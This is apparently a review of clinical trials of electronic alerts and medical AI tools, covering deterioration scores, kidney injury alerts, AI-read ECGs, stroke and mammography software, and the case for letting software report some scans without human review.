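The University of Minnesota tried passive icons on a custom patient list for the Epic Deterioration Index, the score that Stanford and RWJBarnabas used with active alerts. *Implementation of Passive Deterioration Index Alerts in an Intermediate Care Unit* (2025) compares 111 days before the change with 111 days after on a 30-bed unit. When an icon showed an alert, the charge nurse was supposed to assess the patient at the bedside and escalate if necessary.

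Among 301 high-risk patients, the icons made no detectable difference.

| | Before (156 patients) | After (145 patients) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from clinicians' action to the alert | 469 minutes | 359 minutes | 0.96 |
| Deaths | 10.3% | 13.1% | 0.56 |
| Length of stay | 15.7 days | 12.8 days | 0.23 |
| Moves to intensive care | 8.3% | 6.2% | 0.63 |

The study was far too small to rule out a benefit. If the icons had reduced deaths by a third, about five fewer of the 145 patients would have died, a difference that could easily happen by chance.

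Charge nurses recorded that they had seen the alert in only 18.6% of cases. Some may have looked without recording it, but most of those asked preferred interruptive alerts and wanted the score displayed more prominently.

Paging clinicians might not have helped much either. They had typically acted six to eight hours before the alert, so a charge nurse who noticed every icon immediately would often have found the patient already being treated. Gallo and colleagues found better results with active alerts from the same index at Stanford, but the patients and the response expected of staff also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of interrupting people.

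### Passive and interruptive delivery compared

Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, compared pop-up alerts with notices that don't interrupt the clinician. At neurology clinics run by Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, their model estimated patients' risk of attempting suicide in the next 30 days. For 596 visits with an estimated risk of at least 2%, the software randomly showed the clinician either a pop-up or a notice in the patient's summary panel. Clinicians could hover over the notice to see the same information as in the pop-up.

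| | Pop-up (289 visits) | Notice only (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 42% | 4% |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 22% | 4% |

The notice had almost no effect. In the same clinics a year earlier, with no prompt, clinicians had documented an assessment for 8% of similar patients. The main measure is slightly biased towards the pop-up, because the researchers recorded decisions through the software and would have missed clinicians who asked the patient without clicking. The gap between the two in documented assessments is smaller but still large.

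The pop-up interrupted clinicians between five and six times for each additional documented assessment it produced compared with the notice. The model's average risk estimate of about 3.4% implied around 20 suicide attempts after these visits, but the researchers found none in the records. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded, but the model probably overestimated the risk, and most pop-ups concerned patients who were not about to harm themselves. The trial cannot show whether either approach prevents suicide attempts.

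These clinics are a poor guide to how staff would use CONCERN, because a neurologist sees the patient once and is thinking about something else, while a ward team opens the same patient list many times a day. A passive display is more likely to work when staff encounter it repeatedly and the risk develops over hours. The CONCERN preprint does not report how often staff noticed the icon or opened the detail screen. Without those figures, a hospital that copies the display and sees no benefit will not know whether its staff ignored the icon or saw it and had nothing useful to do.

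Clinicians' preferences do not settle the choice, because different groups reasonably want different things. The Minnesota nurses had an icon that was easy to miss, and they wanted more interruption. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* had too many pop-ups and wanted fewer and less disruptive alerts.

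A hospital could combine the two methods by logging who opens a red score and paging the charge nurse if nobody opens it within an hour.

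## Alerts for kidney injury and for high-risk heart tracings

Sepsis alerts and deterioration scores are often wrong, so when patients do no better, inaccurate alerts may be the reason. Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, largely avoid this problem. Doctors diagnose the condition from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, and a computer can find that rise by comparing two test results. Yet large randomised trials of these alerts have found no overall fall in deaths. A Taiwanese trial of alerts based on heart tracings did find a fall in deaths, although its software could only estimate a risk.

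### Pop-up alerts at six Yale hospitals

About 15% of hospital patients develop acute kidney injury. It causes no symptoms, and fewer than half of cases appear in the electronic health record. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether alerting clinicians to the condition would help. Between March 2018 and December 2019, software at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system randomly assigned 6,030 patients with kidney injury to a pop-up alert or a silent one.

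The software checked for a creatinine rise of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or a rise to 1.5 times the lowest value of the past seven days. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients it identified did not have kidney injury, and laboratory errors caused these false positives. The software did not use urine output, so it could miss some cases.

The alert appeared whenever a user who could place orders opened the patient's chart. Users who agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis silenced the alert for 48 hours, but only for themselves, and a typical patient's chart had seven such users. The alert linked to a set of tests and scans but recommended no treatment.

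| | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Death within 14 days | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Kidney injury on the patient's problem list | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Intravenous fluid drip ordered within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Urine test within 24 hours | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Kidney specialist consulted within 14 days | 23.8% | 23.9% |

The relative risk for the main outcome, in the first row, was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). The researchers had decided in advance that a 20% reduction would justify interrupting clinicians, and the interval rules out a reduction that large. The result agrees with that of an earlier trial at the University of Pennsylvania, published in 2015. According to *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, that trial's 2,393 patients had similar outcomes, specialist consultations and prescriptions with and without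 alerts.

### More deaths at two hospitals

Results differed greatly between hospitals, which the overall result does not show. In the table, the counts for teaching hospitals are the totals minus the counts for the other two hospitals.

| Deaths within 14 days | Alert | Usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74–1.06) |
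| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22–2.72) |

Wilson and colleagues suspected that extra fluids had overloaded some patients, but accounting for fluids did not change the association. Accounting for drugs, the number of other alerts, or the share of alerts that went to senior doctors did not change it either. They suggest that the alerts may have distracted clinicians from more important problems, or led them to do something unnecessary for fear of being sued. Larger hospitals may also have had better safeguards, for example against wrong drug doses.

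The researchers doubt that chance explains the deaths, since the p-value was 0.003 and the usual-care death rate matched the rate at the same hospitals two years earlier. But they grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results, and the planned test for differences among all six hospitals gave a weaker p-value of 0.05. Adjusting for age, illness and other factors reduced the relative risk to 1.58, so part of the gap came from differences between the patients.

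The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. The alert group at the two hospitals had about 26 more deaths than the usual-care rate would predict. Across the whole trial, orders for fluid drips were 3.8 percentage points higher with alerts, after adjustment. If the increase was the same at these two hospitals, about 14 more of the 379 patients received a drip. Even if all of those drips had been fatal, nearly half of the extra deaths would remain unexplained. Chance therefore seems a more likely explanation than it would from the p-value of 0.003 alone, but a hospital would be unwise to assume that the alert is harmless. The hospitals had waived patients' consent because they considered the risk minimal, and the safety board did not check each hospital separately.

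### Advice on drugs and tailored recommendations

To give clinicians something specific to do, the Yale group next tested alerts about particular drugs in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023). Wilson's 2025 lecture on the group's work, *A Trial of a “Kidney Action Team” for Hospitalized Patients*, gives results for 5,060 patients taking anti-inflammatory painkillers, certain blood pressure drugs or stomach acid reducers.

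The alerts led more clinicians to stop at least one of these drugs. Kidney injury worsened in 18.8% of patients with the alert and 20.0% of those without it. Death rates were 10.0% and 11.2%. Both differences could be due to chance. Patients on the acid-reducing drugs may have benefited, but Wilson accepts that this could be a false positive. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds March 7, 2025* (2025), a summary of the lecture, notes some doubt about whether the blood pressure drugs harm the kidneys at all.

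In the third trial, KAT-AKI, the alert went to a "kidney action team" of a physician and a pharmacist instead of the patient's own clinicians. In *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Aklilu, Menez and colleagues report results for 4,003 patients at seven hospitals between October 2021 and February 2024. The team reviewed each patient's record and wrote recommendations, usually within an hour. The researchers then randomly decided whether the patient's clinicians would see them, so they could measure how many of the recommended steps clinicians would have taken without seeing the advice.

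Wilson's lecture gives the share of recommendations carried out within 24 hours.

| Type of recommendation | Clinicians saw the advice | Clinicians did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and monitoring | 30% | 16% |
| Fluid balance | 30% | 28% |
| Potassium | 46% | 51% |
| Acid balance of the blood | 35% | 37% |
| Medication | 43% | 27% |
| All | 34% | 24% |

The main outcome (worse kidney injury, dialysis or death) occurred in 19.8% of patients whose clinicians saw the advice and 18.4% of the others, a difference of 1.4 points (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 3.8). Clinicians called the advice helpful in 147 of 188 survey responses, but it changed little of what they did. Those who saw it carried out 693 more recommendations than those who didn't, or about one extra for every three patients, and many of these were tests. KAT-AKI is therefore strong evidence against sending advice in a note,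 but weaker evidence against the treatments the team recommended.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, reviewed 13 studies covering 41,837 patients and found no link between alerts and lower mortality. Patients with alerts had less progression of kidney injury but more dialysis. Study design may account for some of the more positive results. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, seven of ten non-randomised studies reported better outcomes, while the randomised trials had less favourable results.

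### Acting before the injury

By the time creatinine rises, the kidneys have already lost function, so an earlier warning might work better. *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients* (Churpek, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the University of Chicago. The researchers used a machine-learning score to identify patients at risk and randomly assigned 180 of them to usual care or an early visit from a kidney specialist, who also spoke with the patient's clinicians.

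Kidney injury developed in 42% of patients with the early visit and 36% of those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Clinicians fully followed only 48% of the recommendations from early visits. They followed 41% of those about drugs, fluids and blood pressure support, compared with 68% when a specialist saw a usual-care patient, usually after kidney injury had developed. Clinicians may see a warning about a future problem as less urgent than a problem the patient already has.

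A larger trial, BigpAK-2, shows that prevention can work. Zarbock and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,180 surgical patients whose urine tests showed a high risk of kidney injury to either usual care or a set of preventive measures. Churpek and colleagues report that moderate or severe injury occurred in 14.4% of patients assigned to the measures and 22.3% of those assigned to usual care, or about one fewer case for every 13 patients. Staff delivered the full set of measures to 47% of the prevention group and 5% of the usual-care group. This 42-point difference is more than four times the difference in KAT-AKI. The two trials also studied different patients, but the comparison suggests that an alert has to change a lot of care before it changes outcomes.

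### The Taiwanese heart-tracing trial

In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) used software that estimates a patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The trial covered 15,965 patients of 39 physicians. For half of the patients, chosen at random, the physician could see an AI report and was sent a warning message if the risk was high. High risk meant a score above that of 95% of a wider reference population, and about one hospital patient in ten scored that high.

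| | AI alert | Usual care | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 90 days, all patients | 3.6% | 4.3% | 0.83 (0.70–0.99) |
| Deaths within 90 days, high-risk patients | not given in the abstract | not given in the abstract | 0.69 (0.53–0.90) |
| Deaths from heart disease, high-risk patients | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.07 (0.01–0.56) |

Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, puts the reduction at about seven deaths per 100 high-risk patients. With about 800 such patients in each group, that is about 56 fewer deaths. A fall of 0.7 percentage points among 8,000 patients gives the same number, so nearly all of the benefit was among the patients who triggered warnings, as one would expect if the warnings caused it.

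The fall of more than 90% in deaths from heart disease is uncertain because it rests on roughly two deaths compared with 19. It accounts for less than a third of the lives saved. High-risk patients in the usual-care group also died more often of sepsis and cancer, and the software's score tended to be higher in patients with a fast heart rate or a high early warning score. The software therefore seems to detect serious illness in general as well as heart disease.

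The warning left treatment decisions to physicians. In the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023), Chin Lin, one of the researchers, says they asked doctors to take the alert seriously and decide on the best care. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care and other advanced treatment, but Lin and colleagues say they do not fully know how the alerts reduced deaths.

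Insight's *Theory to Therapy*, a commentary from a consultancy, objects that physicians knew which patients had alerts and may have given them more care regardless of their actual risk. Alerts are meant to prompt extra care, so this is not necessarily a bias, but it would be if the same 39 physicians gave scarce beds or time to flagged patients at the expense of equally ill patients in the other group. The trial would then overstate the alert's benefit in a hospital that used it for everyone. Several of the researchers may also profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

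### Why the results differ

Wilson argues that an alert cannot work if clinicians already know about the problem, do not care about it, have no specific action to take, or take an action that makes no difference.

Clinicians may have already known about many of the kidney injuries, which could explain part of the Yale result. They recorded kidney injury for 63% of patients without an alert and 70% with one. If the alert gave them new information about only that extra 7%, and halved those patients' risk of a bad outcome, the overall rate would fall by about 0.7 points, far too little for a trial designed to detect a fall of about five points. But records are a poor guide to what clinicians know, and a quarter of responses to the KAT-AKI survey indicated that the advice had helped the clinician recognise kidney injury early. Nobody has reported how many of the Taiwanese patients their physicians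 were already worried about.

The lack of a named action explains much less. Clinicians in KAT-AKI received detailed, personalized advice and the trial found no benefit, while the Taiwanese alert gave no instructions and was followed by fewer deaths. Clinicians also don't always take the action an alert names. In another trial, of software that looks for weak hearts on ECGs, the alert suggested an ultrasound scan, and the researchers sent another email to doctors who neither ordered the scan nor explained why, according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*.

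A better explanation is whether clinicians have an effective treatment to give. Kidney injury has many causes, so fluids that help a dehydrated patient may harm one with heart failure. Jay Koyner, one of the Chicago researchers, says in Pharmacy Times (2026) that researchers still need to find out which drug changes improve outcomes. Accuracy cannot make up for the lack of an effective treatment. Under the threshold rule C/(B + C), if the benefit of a true alert, B, is zero, the threshold is 100%, and even a certain diagnosis does not justify an interruption.

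Intensive care, by contrast, can support a failing heart or lungs before doctors know the cause. Other ECG trials fit this explanation. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial of alerts for heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, which hospitals routinely open with a balloon. Emergency patients had this treatment after a median of 82 minutes with the alert and 96 without it. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes a trial of software that detects weak hearts in hospital patients. The AI results changed neither the share of patients who had a heart ultrasound (17.1% with AI, 17.3% without) nor the share who died (4.3% and 4.5%).

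The Taiwanese result could still be due to chance. The confidence interval for all patients only just excludes no effect, and the trial has no close replication. In their 2026 review, Taj and colleagues found no other randomised trial whose main result was a mortality benefit. The Yale trial is less likely to have missed a large benefit by chance. If the pop-up had cut deaths by 31%, as the warnings seemed to do for high-risk patients in Taiwan, the Yale death rate would have fallen by 2.8 percentage points, and the trial's confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 1.7. A 10% reduction, the smallest that the Taiwanese interval for high-risk patients allows, would be 0.9 points, which the Yale trial could easily have missed.

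## Medical images: urgent notifications, second checks and autonomous reports

Software that reads medical images can send an urgent message about a scan that no radiologist has read yet, check a radiologist's reading, or issue a report without any clinician looking at the image. These three uses differ most in what happens after an error.

| Arrangement | Example | If the software misses a case | If it raises a false alarm |
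|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent notification | Blocked brain artery | A radiologist still reads the scan, at the usual speed | The stroke team looks at a scan it did not need to see |
| Second check | Breast screening | The result depends on the radiologists, as it did before | A radiologist looks again |
| Autonomous report | Diabetic eye screening | Nobody looks until the next test or the first symptoms | A specialist examines a healthy patient |

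### Blocked brain arteries

In a large vessel occlusion, a clot blocks one of the brain's main arteries. Doctors can remove the clot by thrombectomy, using a device passed through an artery, usually from the groin. Unlike most kidney injuries, this kind of stroke has a specific, effective treatment, but delay reduces the benefit. NHS England's *‘Life-changing’ AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that every 20 minutes of delay lowers the chance of full recovery by about 1%.

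Viz LVO is a program that analyses CT angiograms, which use dye to show the arteries. The scanner sends the images to a remote server, where the software looks for a blocked artery. If it finds one, it sends an alert to the stroke team's phones, and the team can view the images and message each other in the same app. A radiologist still reads the original scan. According to *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)*, Viz.ai's stroke software received US clearance in 2018 and is used at more than 1,700 hospitals.

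*Computer-aided imaging analysis in acute ischemic stroke* describes an early test on 875 patients, in which Viz LVO had a sensitivity of 90.1% and a specificity of 82.5%. Because 46% of those patients had a blocked artery, about four in five alerts would have been right. If only 10% had one, 36% of alerts would be right at the same sensitivity and specificity.

### The Houston trial

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested Viz LVO at four stroke hospitals in the Houston area. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, like the Saudi sepsis trial, so the hospitals turned on the alerts one at a time, between 2021 and early 2022. The order was random, except that the main academic hospital went last. The analysis covered 243 patients who came through the emergency department and had a thrombectomy.

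| | Before alerts (140 patients) | With alerts (103 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to thrombectomy | 100 minutes | 88 minutes |
| Median time from first scan to thrombectomy | 85 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Living independently at 90 days | 32% | 42% |
| Died | 31% | 13% |

Thrombectomy began 11.2 minutes sooner with the alerts, after adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). Also adjusting for the passage of time barely changed the estimate but widened the interval (0.5 to 22.1 minutes). The difference in independence at 90 days could easily be due to chance.

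Based on NHS England's figure, saving 11 minutes would raise the chance of full recovery by only about half a percentage point, which a trial of this size could not detect. The fall in deaths is far too large for an 11-minute gain to explain. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues have no clear explanation for the fall, but they note that fewer patients in the alert group had a blocked internal carotid artery (13% versus 21%), which carries a higher risk of death.

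The trial included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so it cannot show how many strokes the software missed or how many false alerts the teams received. The alerts also came with the messaging app, so staff may have worked faster because they could all see the same scan and plan together, or because they knew colleagues could see how long they took.

### Later stroke studies

A larger improvement followed the introduction of Viz LVO at a hospital in the Miami area. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 84 thrombectomy patients from the two years before with 138 from the two years after. The median time from arrival to thrombectomy fell from 109 minutes to 75, with no earlier downward trend to explain it. Deaths and transfers to hospice hardly changed. Only about half of the time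 saved came after staff had read the angiogram. Akhter and colleagues, one of whom works for Viz.ai, suggest that the app also saved time by telling every team at once that a possible stroke patient had arrived, a feature that does not depend on software reading the scan.

Other hospitals have had mixed results. *Non-Contrast Computed Tomography-Based Triage and Notification for Large Vessel Occlusion Stroke* reports faster treatment and better outcomes after a hospital introduced software that analyzes CT scans taken without dye. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, found no change in treatment times with a similar tool, and only 53% of its alerts were correct (Soun, Zolyan and colleagues, 2023, *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow*). *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* cites a study in which radiologists reported scans no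 faster with software that flagged suspected brain bleeds.

The largest study of stroke notification, *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* by Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, compared 26 hospitals that introduced a program called Brainomix 360 Stroke with 81 others. Between 2019–20 and 2022–23, the share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy rose from 2.3% to 4.6% at the 26 hospitals and from 1.6% to 2.6% at the others. If the share at the 26 hospitals had grown by the same proportion as at the others, it would have reached about 3.7%, so on this comparison the software accounts for less than one percentage point of the increase. The true effect could be larger, because 69% of the comparison hospitals were also using stroke software by the end.

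NHS England also reports that patients left for a specialist centre 64 minutes sooner with the software. This figure compares two groups within the 26 hospitals: the roughly half of patients for whom doctors used the software, and the rest. Patients in the first group were also about twice as likely to receive clot-dissolving drugs (17.7% vs 9.0%). If the software had caused that difference, the hospitals' overall use of these drugs should have risen after they introduced the software, but drug use fell from 15.0% to 13.2%, with a similar fall elsewhere. The gap in drug treatment therefore probably reflects which patients' scans staff chose to process, and part of the 64-minute difference may too.

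The software processed the scans of around 15,000 patients, which is the number NHS England says "directly benefitted". About 900 of them had a thrombectomy. With the software, 47.1% of patients were independent at discharge, compared with 45.6% without it, and 10.5% of patients in both groups died in hospital. Nagaratnam and colleagues, some of whom work for Brainomix, accept that their study cannot prove that the software caused the improvements.

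Better evidence on outcomes comes from stroke software that classifies the cause of each stroke and recommends treatment instead of sending an urgent alert. NR Times' *AI tool improves stroke care and outcomes, study finds* (2026) describes a Chinese trial of this software with 21,603 patients at 77 hospitals, in which patients did better in the long term.

### A second look at breast scans

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). If either sees something suspicious, they meet with a senior colleague to decide whether to recall her for more tests. The PRAIM study added software to this process at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818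 women aged 50 to 69.

The software, Vara MG, gives each examination a score from 0 to 1. It tags roughly the lowest 60% as normal and classes about 1.5% as highly suspicious. Radiologists read the highly suspicious scans without seeing that classification. If a radiologist calls one of them normal, a prompt to reconsider appears, with the suspicious area marked. She can accept or reject it. Because she has already made her own judgement, the prompt is less likely to cause automation bias.

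| Step | Number of women |
|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the software | 260,739 |
| The software classed the scan as highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist called it normal and saw the prompt | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the prompt | 1,077 |
| Radiologists recalled the woman | 541 |
| Further tests found cancer | 204 |

Prompts appeared for fewer than one woman in 100. One prompt in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, whereas an event followed only 4% of P-WIN's alerts in the Philadelphia children's unit. Of the recalls that followed an accepted prompt, 38% found cancer, compared with 14% of all recalls in the group. A second radiologist also read each scan, so some of these 204 cancers might have been found without the prompts, although Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would have missed them.

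After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

These comparisons depend heavily on the adjustment, because the study was not randomised. Radiologists could choose the software or their usual viewer for each scan, and they could see the "normal" tags in the worklist before choosing. Some read the tagged scans with the software and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. Without the correction, the recall rate was higher with the software (44.5 per 1,000, versus 38.4) and the detection rates were closer (6.4 and 6.0).

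The number of prompts provides a rough check on the adjusted result. Even if radiologists would have missed all 204 cancers without the prompts, the prompts would have added only 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, slightly less than the adjusted increase of 1.0, so the adjusted estimate is plausible but may be a little high. The "normal" tags could also have helped by leaving radiologists more time for difficult scans.

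Finding more cancers does not always help patients. The extra cancers included about 0.6 cases per 1,000 women of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never cause harm. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. The researchers expect to need two or three years of follow-up to learn whether fewer women develop cancer between screenings. Follow-up should also show how many of the 1,156 prompts that radiologists did not accept pointed to real cancers.

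### Leaving normal scans unread

PRAIM also gives some of the best evidence on delegating cases to software, because radiologists read the scans that the software had tagged as normal. The group that used the software had 154,891 such scans. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women with these scans and found cancer in 20. For the other 1,885, the "normal" tag was correct as far as anyone knows.

The radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged scan. At that rate, reading 154,891 scans twice takes about 3,400 hours, or roughly 170 hours for each cancer found. A health service with too few radiologists might find more cancers by using those hours to screen more women.

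Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans the software tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and recalls would have been 15% lower. This is the strongest numerical case for autonomy in breast screening, but it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they do now. They might recall women more readily if they saw only scans that the software had not cleared.

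The share of work saved would also be smaller than the share of scans left unread. The software tagged 59% of scans in this group as normal, but leaving them unread would save about 46% of the reading time, because radiologists read them faster than the others, which took an average of 67 seconds.

A less drastic option is to use only one reader for some scans. In MASAI, a randomised trial that Eisemann and colleagues cite, software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan. Detection was about 20% higher than with standard double reading, and the recall rate was 2.2%, compared with 2.0%.

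### Eye screening without a specialist

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, an autonomous system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye. The system, now sold as LumineticsCore, does not need a clinician to interpret the images. Staff at a general clinic photograph both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

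In the trial behind the authorisation, which Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018, the software gave a result for 819 people at ten primary care sites. It referred 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease (87%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (90%). A specialist examines the people it refers, so in practice the software's result is final only for those it clears. In the trial, it should have referred 25 of the 581 people it cleared (4%).

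Two features of this task make such errors easier to accept. The disease usually progresses slowly, so screening a year later gives a second chance to find it, and many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination. The authorisation excludes people with symptoms such as persistent loss of vision, and a negative result does not rule out other eye diseases, such as glaucoma. The manufacturer has said it accepts liability for the software's diagnoses, so the clinic's doctor does not have to answer for them.

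### Signing off normal chest X-rays

Software for chest X-rays can report the images it rates most likely to be normal and leave the rest to radiologists. One such product, ChestLink, received European clearance in 2022. Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran it on old X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It missed 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, including 1 of the 617 with a critical finding. By the same standard, the hospitals' original reports had missed over a quarter of the abnormal X-rays and about 6% of the critical ones.

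To be this safe, the software had to be so cautious that it would have signed off only 120 X-rays, or 28% of the normal ones and 8% of the total. It would sign off a larger share in a population with fewer sick patients, such as people referred by a family doctor. Smith and colleagues (2023) studied 4,654 such X-rays at two NHS trusts, where the software classed 20% as normal with high confidence. It was wrong about 36 of those 930, or 4%, but the radiologists who audited the errors judged none clinically significant.

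Responsibility is less clear here than for the eye system, because the hospital also chooses to let some X-rays go unread by a human. A missed tumour could be the fault of the manufacturer's software, the hospital's threshold or a doctor who left out a relevant symptom when requesting the X-ray.

### The case for delegating some cases

*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) argues that software should decide some cases alone. It points out that adding software to a clinician's work has not reliably improved performance, and can make it worse if a wrong suggestion anchors her judgement. Checking every output also takes up time that the software was supposed to save. And a clinician who must approve results she cannot evaluate may become a "liability sink", held responsible for the software's mistakes.

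One proposal is to send each case to the software alone, a clinician alone, or both together. The choice would depend on the software's confidence, the type of task, the patient's history, the harm an error could cause, and the known weaknesses of both software and clinicians.

Their example is COBIx, a program that examines biopsies from the large bowel. These make up about 10% of the tissue samples that laboratories receive, and 30% to 40% of them are normal. Under the proposal, COBIx would report a biopsy alone only if all of the following were true:

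- The image is sharp and contains enough of the right tissue.
- The software is confident that the biopsy is normal.
- The doctor who took the biopsy saw nothing abnormal in the bowel.
- The patient has no history, such as a transplant, that suggests a disease the software has not learned to recognise.

A pathologist would review everything else, with help from the software when it is confident that a result is abnormal. The third condition is the most useful safeguard because it relies on evidence that the software did not produce. If the software and the doctor who examined the bowel tend to make different mistakes, they will rarely both miss the same diseased patient.

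The paper reports no results from using COBIx in this way, so it does not yet show that the proposal works. Two of its authors co-founded Histofy, which develops AI for pathology. Jia and colleagues state that regulators have approved no device for autonomous use, but this overlooks the eye system. They acknowledge some drawbacks of their approach. Trainees would see fewer normal samples, and experienced pathologists might start to expect disease and overdiagnose it. Clinicians who audit the software for its manufacturer could also become the new liability sinks.

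### Learning when to defer

CoDoC, which Google DeepMind and Google Research published in 2023, learns from past cases when to defer to a clinician. According to DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, it needs the image-reading software's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each case, but not the image itself. It then estimates whether the software or the clinician is more accurate at each level of confidence.

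Suppose the software was right 99% of the time and clinicians 97% on past scans with scores below 0.05, while on scans with scores near 0.5 the software was right 60% of the time and clinicians 85%. CoDoC would accept the software's answer for a new scan with a score of 0.02 and send one with a score of 0.5 to a clinician.

On old British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than common clinical workflows and missed no additional cancers. In other simulations, clinicians had to read two thirds fewer cases. DeepMind describes the work as theoretical, and all the tests used historical data. PRAIM used a related method in live screening, though radiologists still read every scan.

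Jia and colleagues object that CoDoC treats all decisions as equally important. A confident cancer finding would bypass the clinician just as a confident normal result would, even though the patient with the cancer finding then faces a biopsy or surgery. Their own scheme would let the software act alone only on normal results.

### What human review can still catch

Clinician review is most valuable for errors that are too rare to appear in tests. DeepMind says that CoDoC typically needs only a few hundred training cases. If software makes no mistakes in 300 cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. To show that the software misses fewer than one cancer in 5,000 scans, a hospital would need about 15,000 scans without a miss.

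Patients and equipment also change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography software in the NHS. On 115,973 old mammograms, the software found more cancers than the first radiologist to read them (a sensitivity of 54%, compared with 44%). But when researchers ran it silently at 12 sites, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the new data differed too much from the old. If the software had been reporting alone, women would have received results based on the wrong threshold until someone noticed.

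Without human readers, a hospital would find it hard to notice if the software began missing more cancers. PRAIM's researchers know about the 20 cancers in scans tagged as normal only because radiologists read those scans. If a hospital stopped reading such scans and audited a random 5% of 154,891 of them, it would expect to find one missed cancer. If the software began to miss twice as many, the audit would find about two, and the difference could easily be chance. The hospital might not notice the change until the missed cancers caused symptoms, which could take years.

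Human readers are also an imperfect check, particularly when they know the software's result. Among scans the software tagged as normal, 1.3 cancers per 10,000 were found when at least one of the two radiologists used the software, and 2.3 per 10,000 when neither did. The numbers are small, and radiologists may have moved the more worrying scans to their usual viewer, without the software. But the tag may also have led some of them to look less carefully. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for a tagged scan and 30 seconds for a scan with no tag or prompt.

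Accountability is a separate argument for review. A patient whose cancer goes undetected can ask a radiologist to explain the reading, and a regulator can examine the radiologist's other work. When software acts alone, someone still has to investigate the error, tell other patients who may be affected and pay compensation. A manufacturer that accepts liability covers the compensation, but the hospital needs a named person with the authority to switch the software off.

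How soon someone would discover an error also matters. Diabetic eye screening gives another chance to catch an error within a year, and clinicians can immediately check a biopsy result against a normal bowel examination. A missed clot in a brain artery can cause permanent disability within hours, so software that sends urgent stroke alerts is poorly suited to clearing scans without a radiologist.

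## Language models that review care and raise flags

Most alert systems use only numbers and coded entries. A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can also process the notes clinicians write in their own words. Developers give the model the patient's record, or tools to search it, and written instructions about what to flag.

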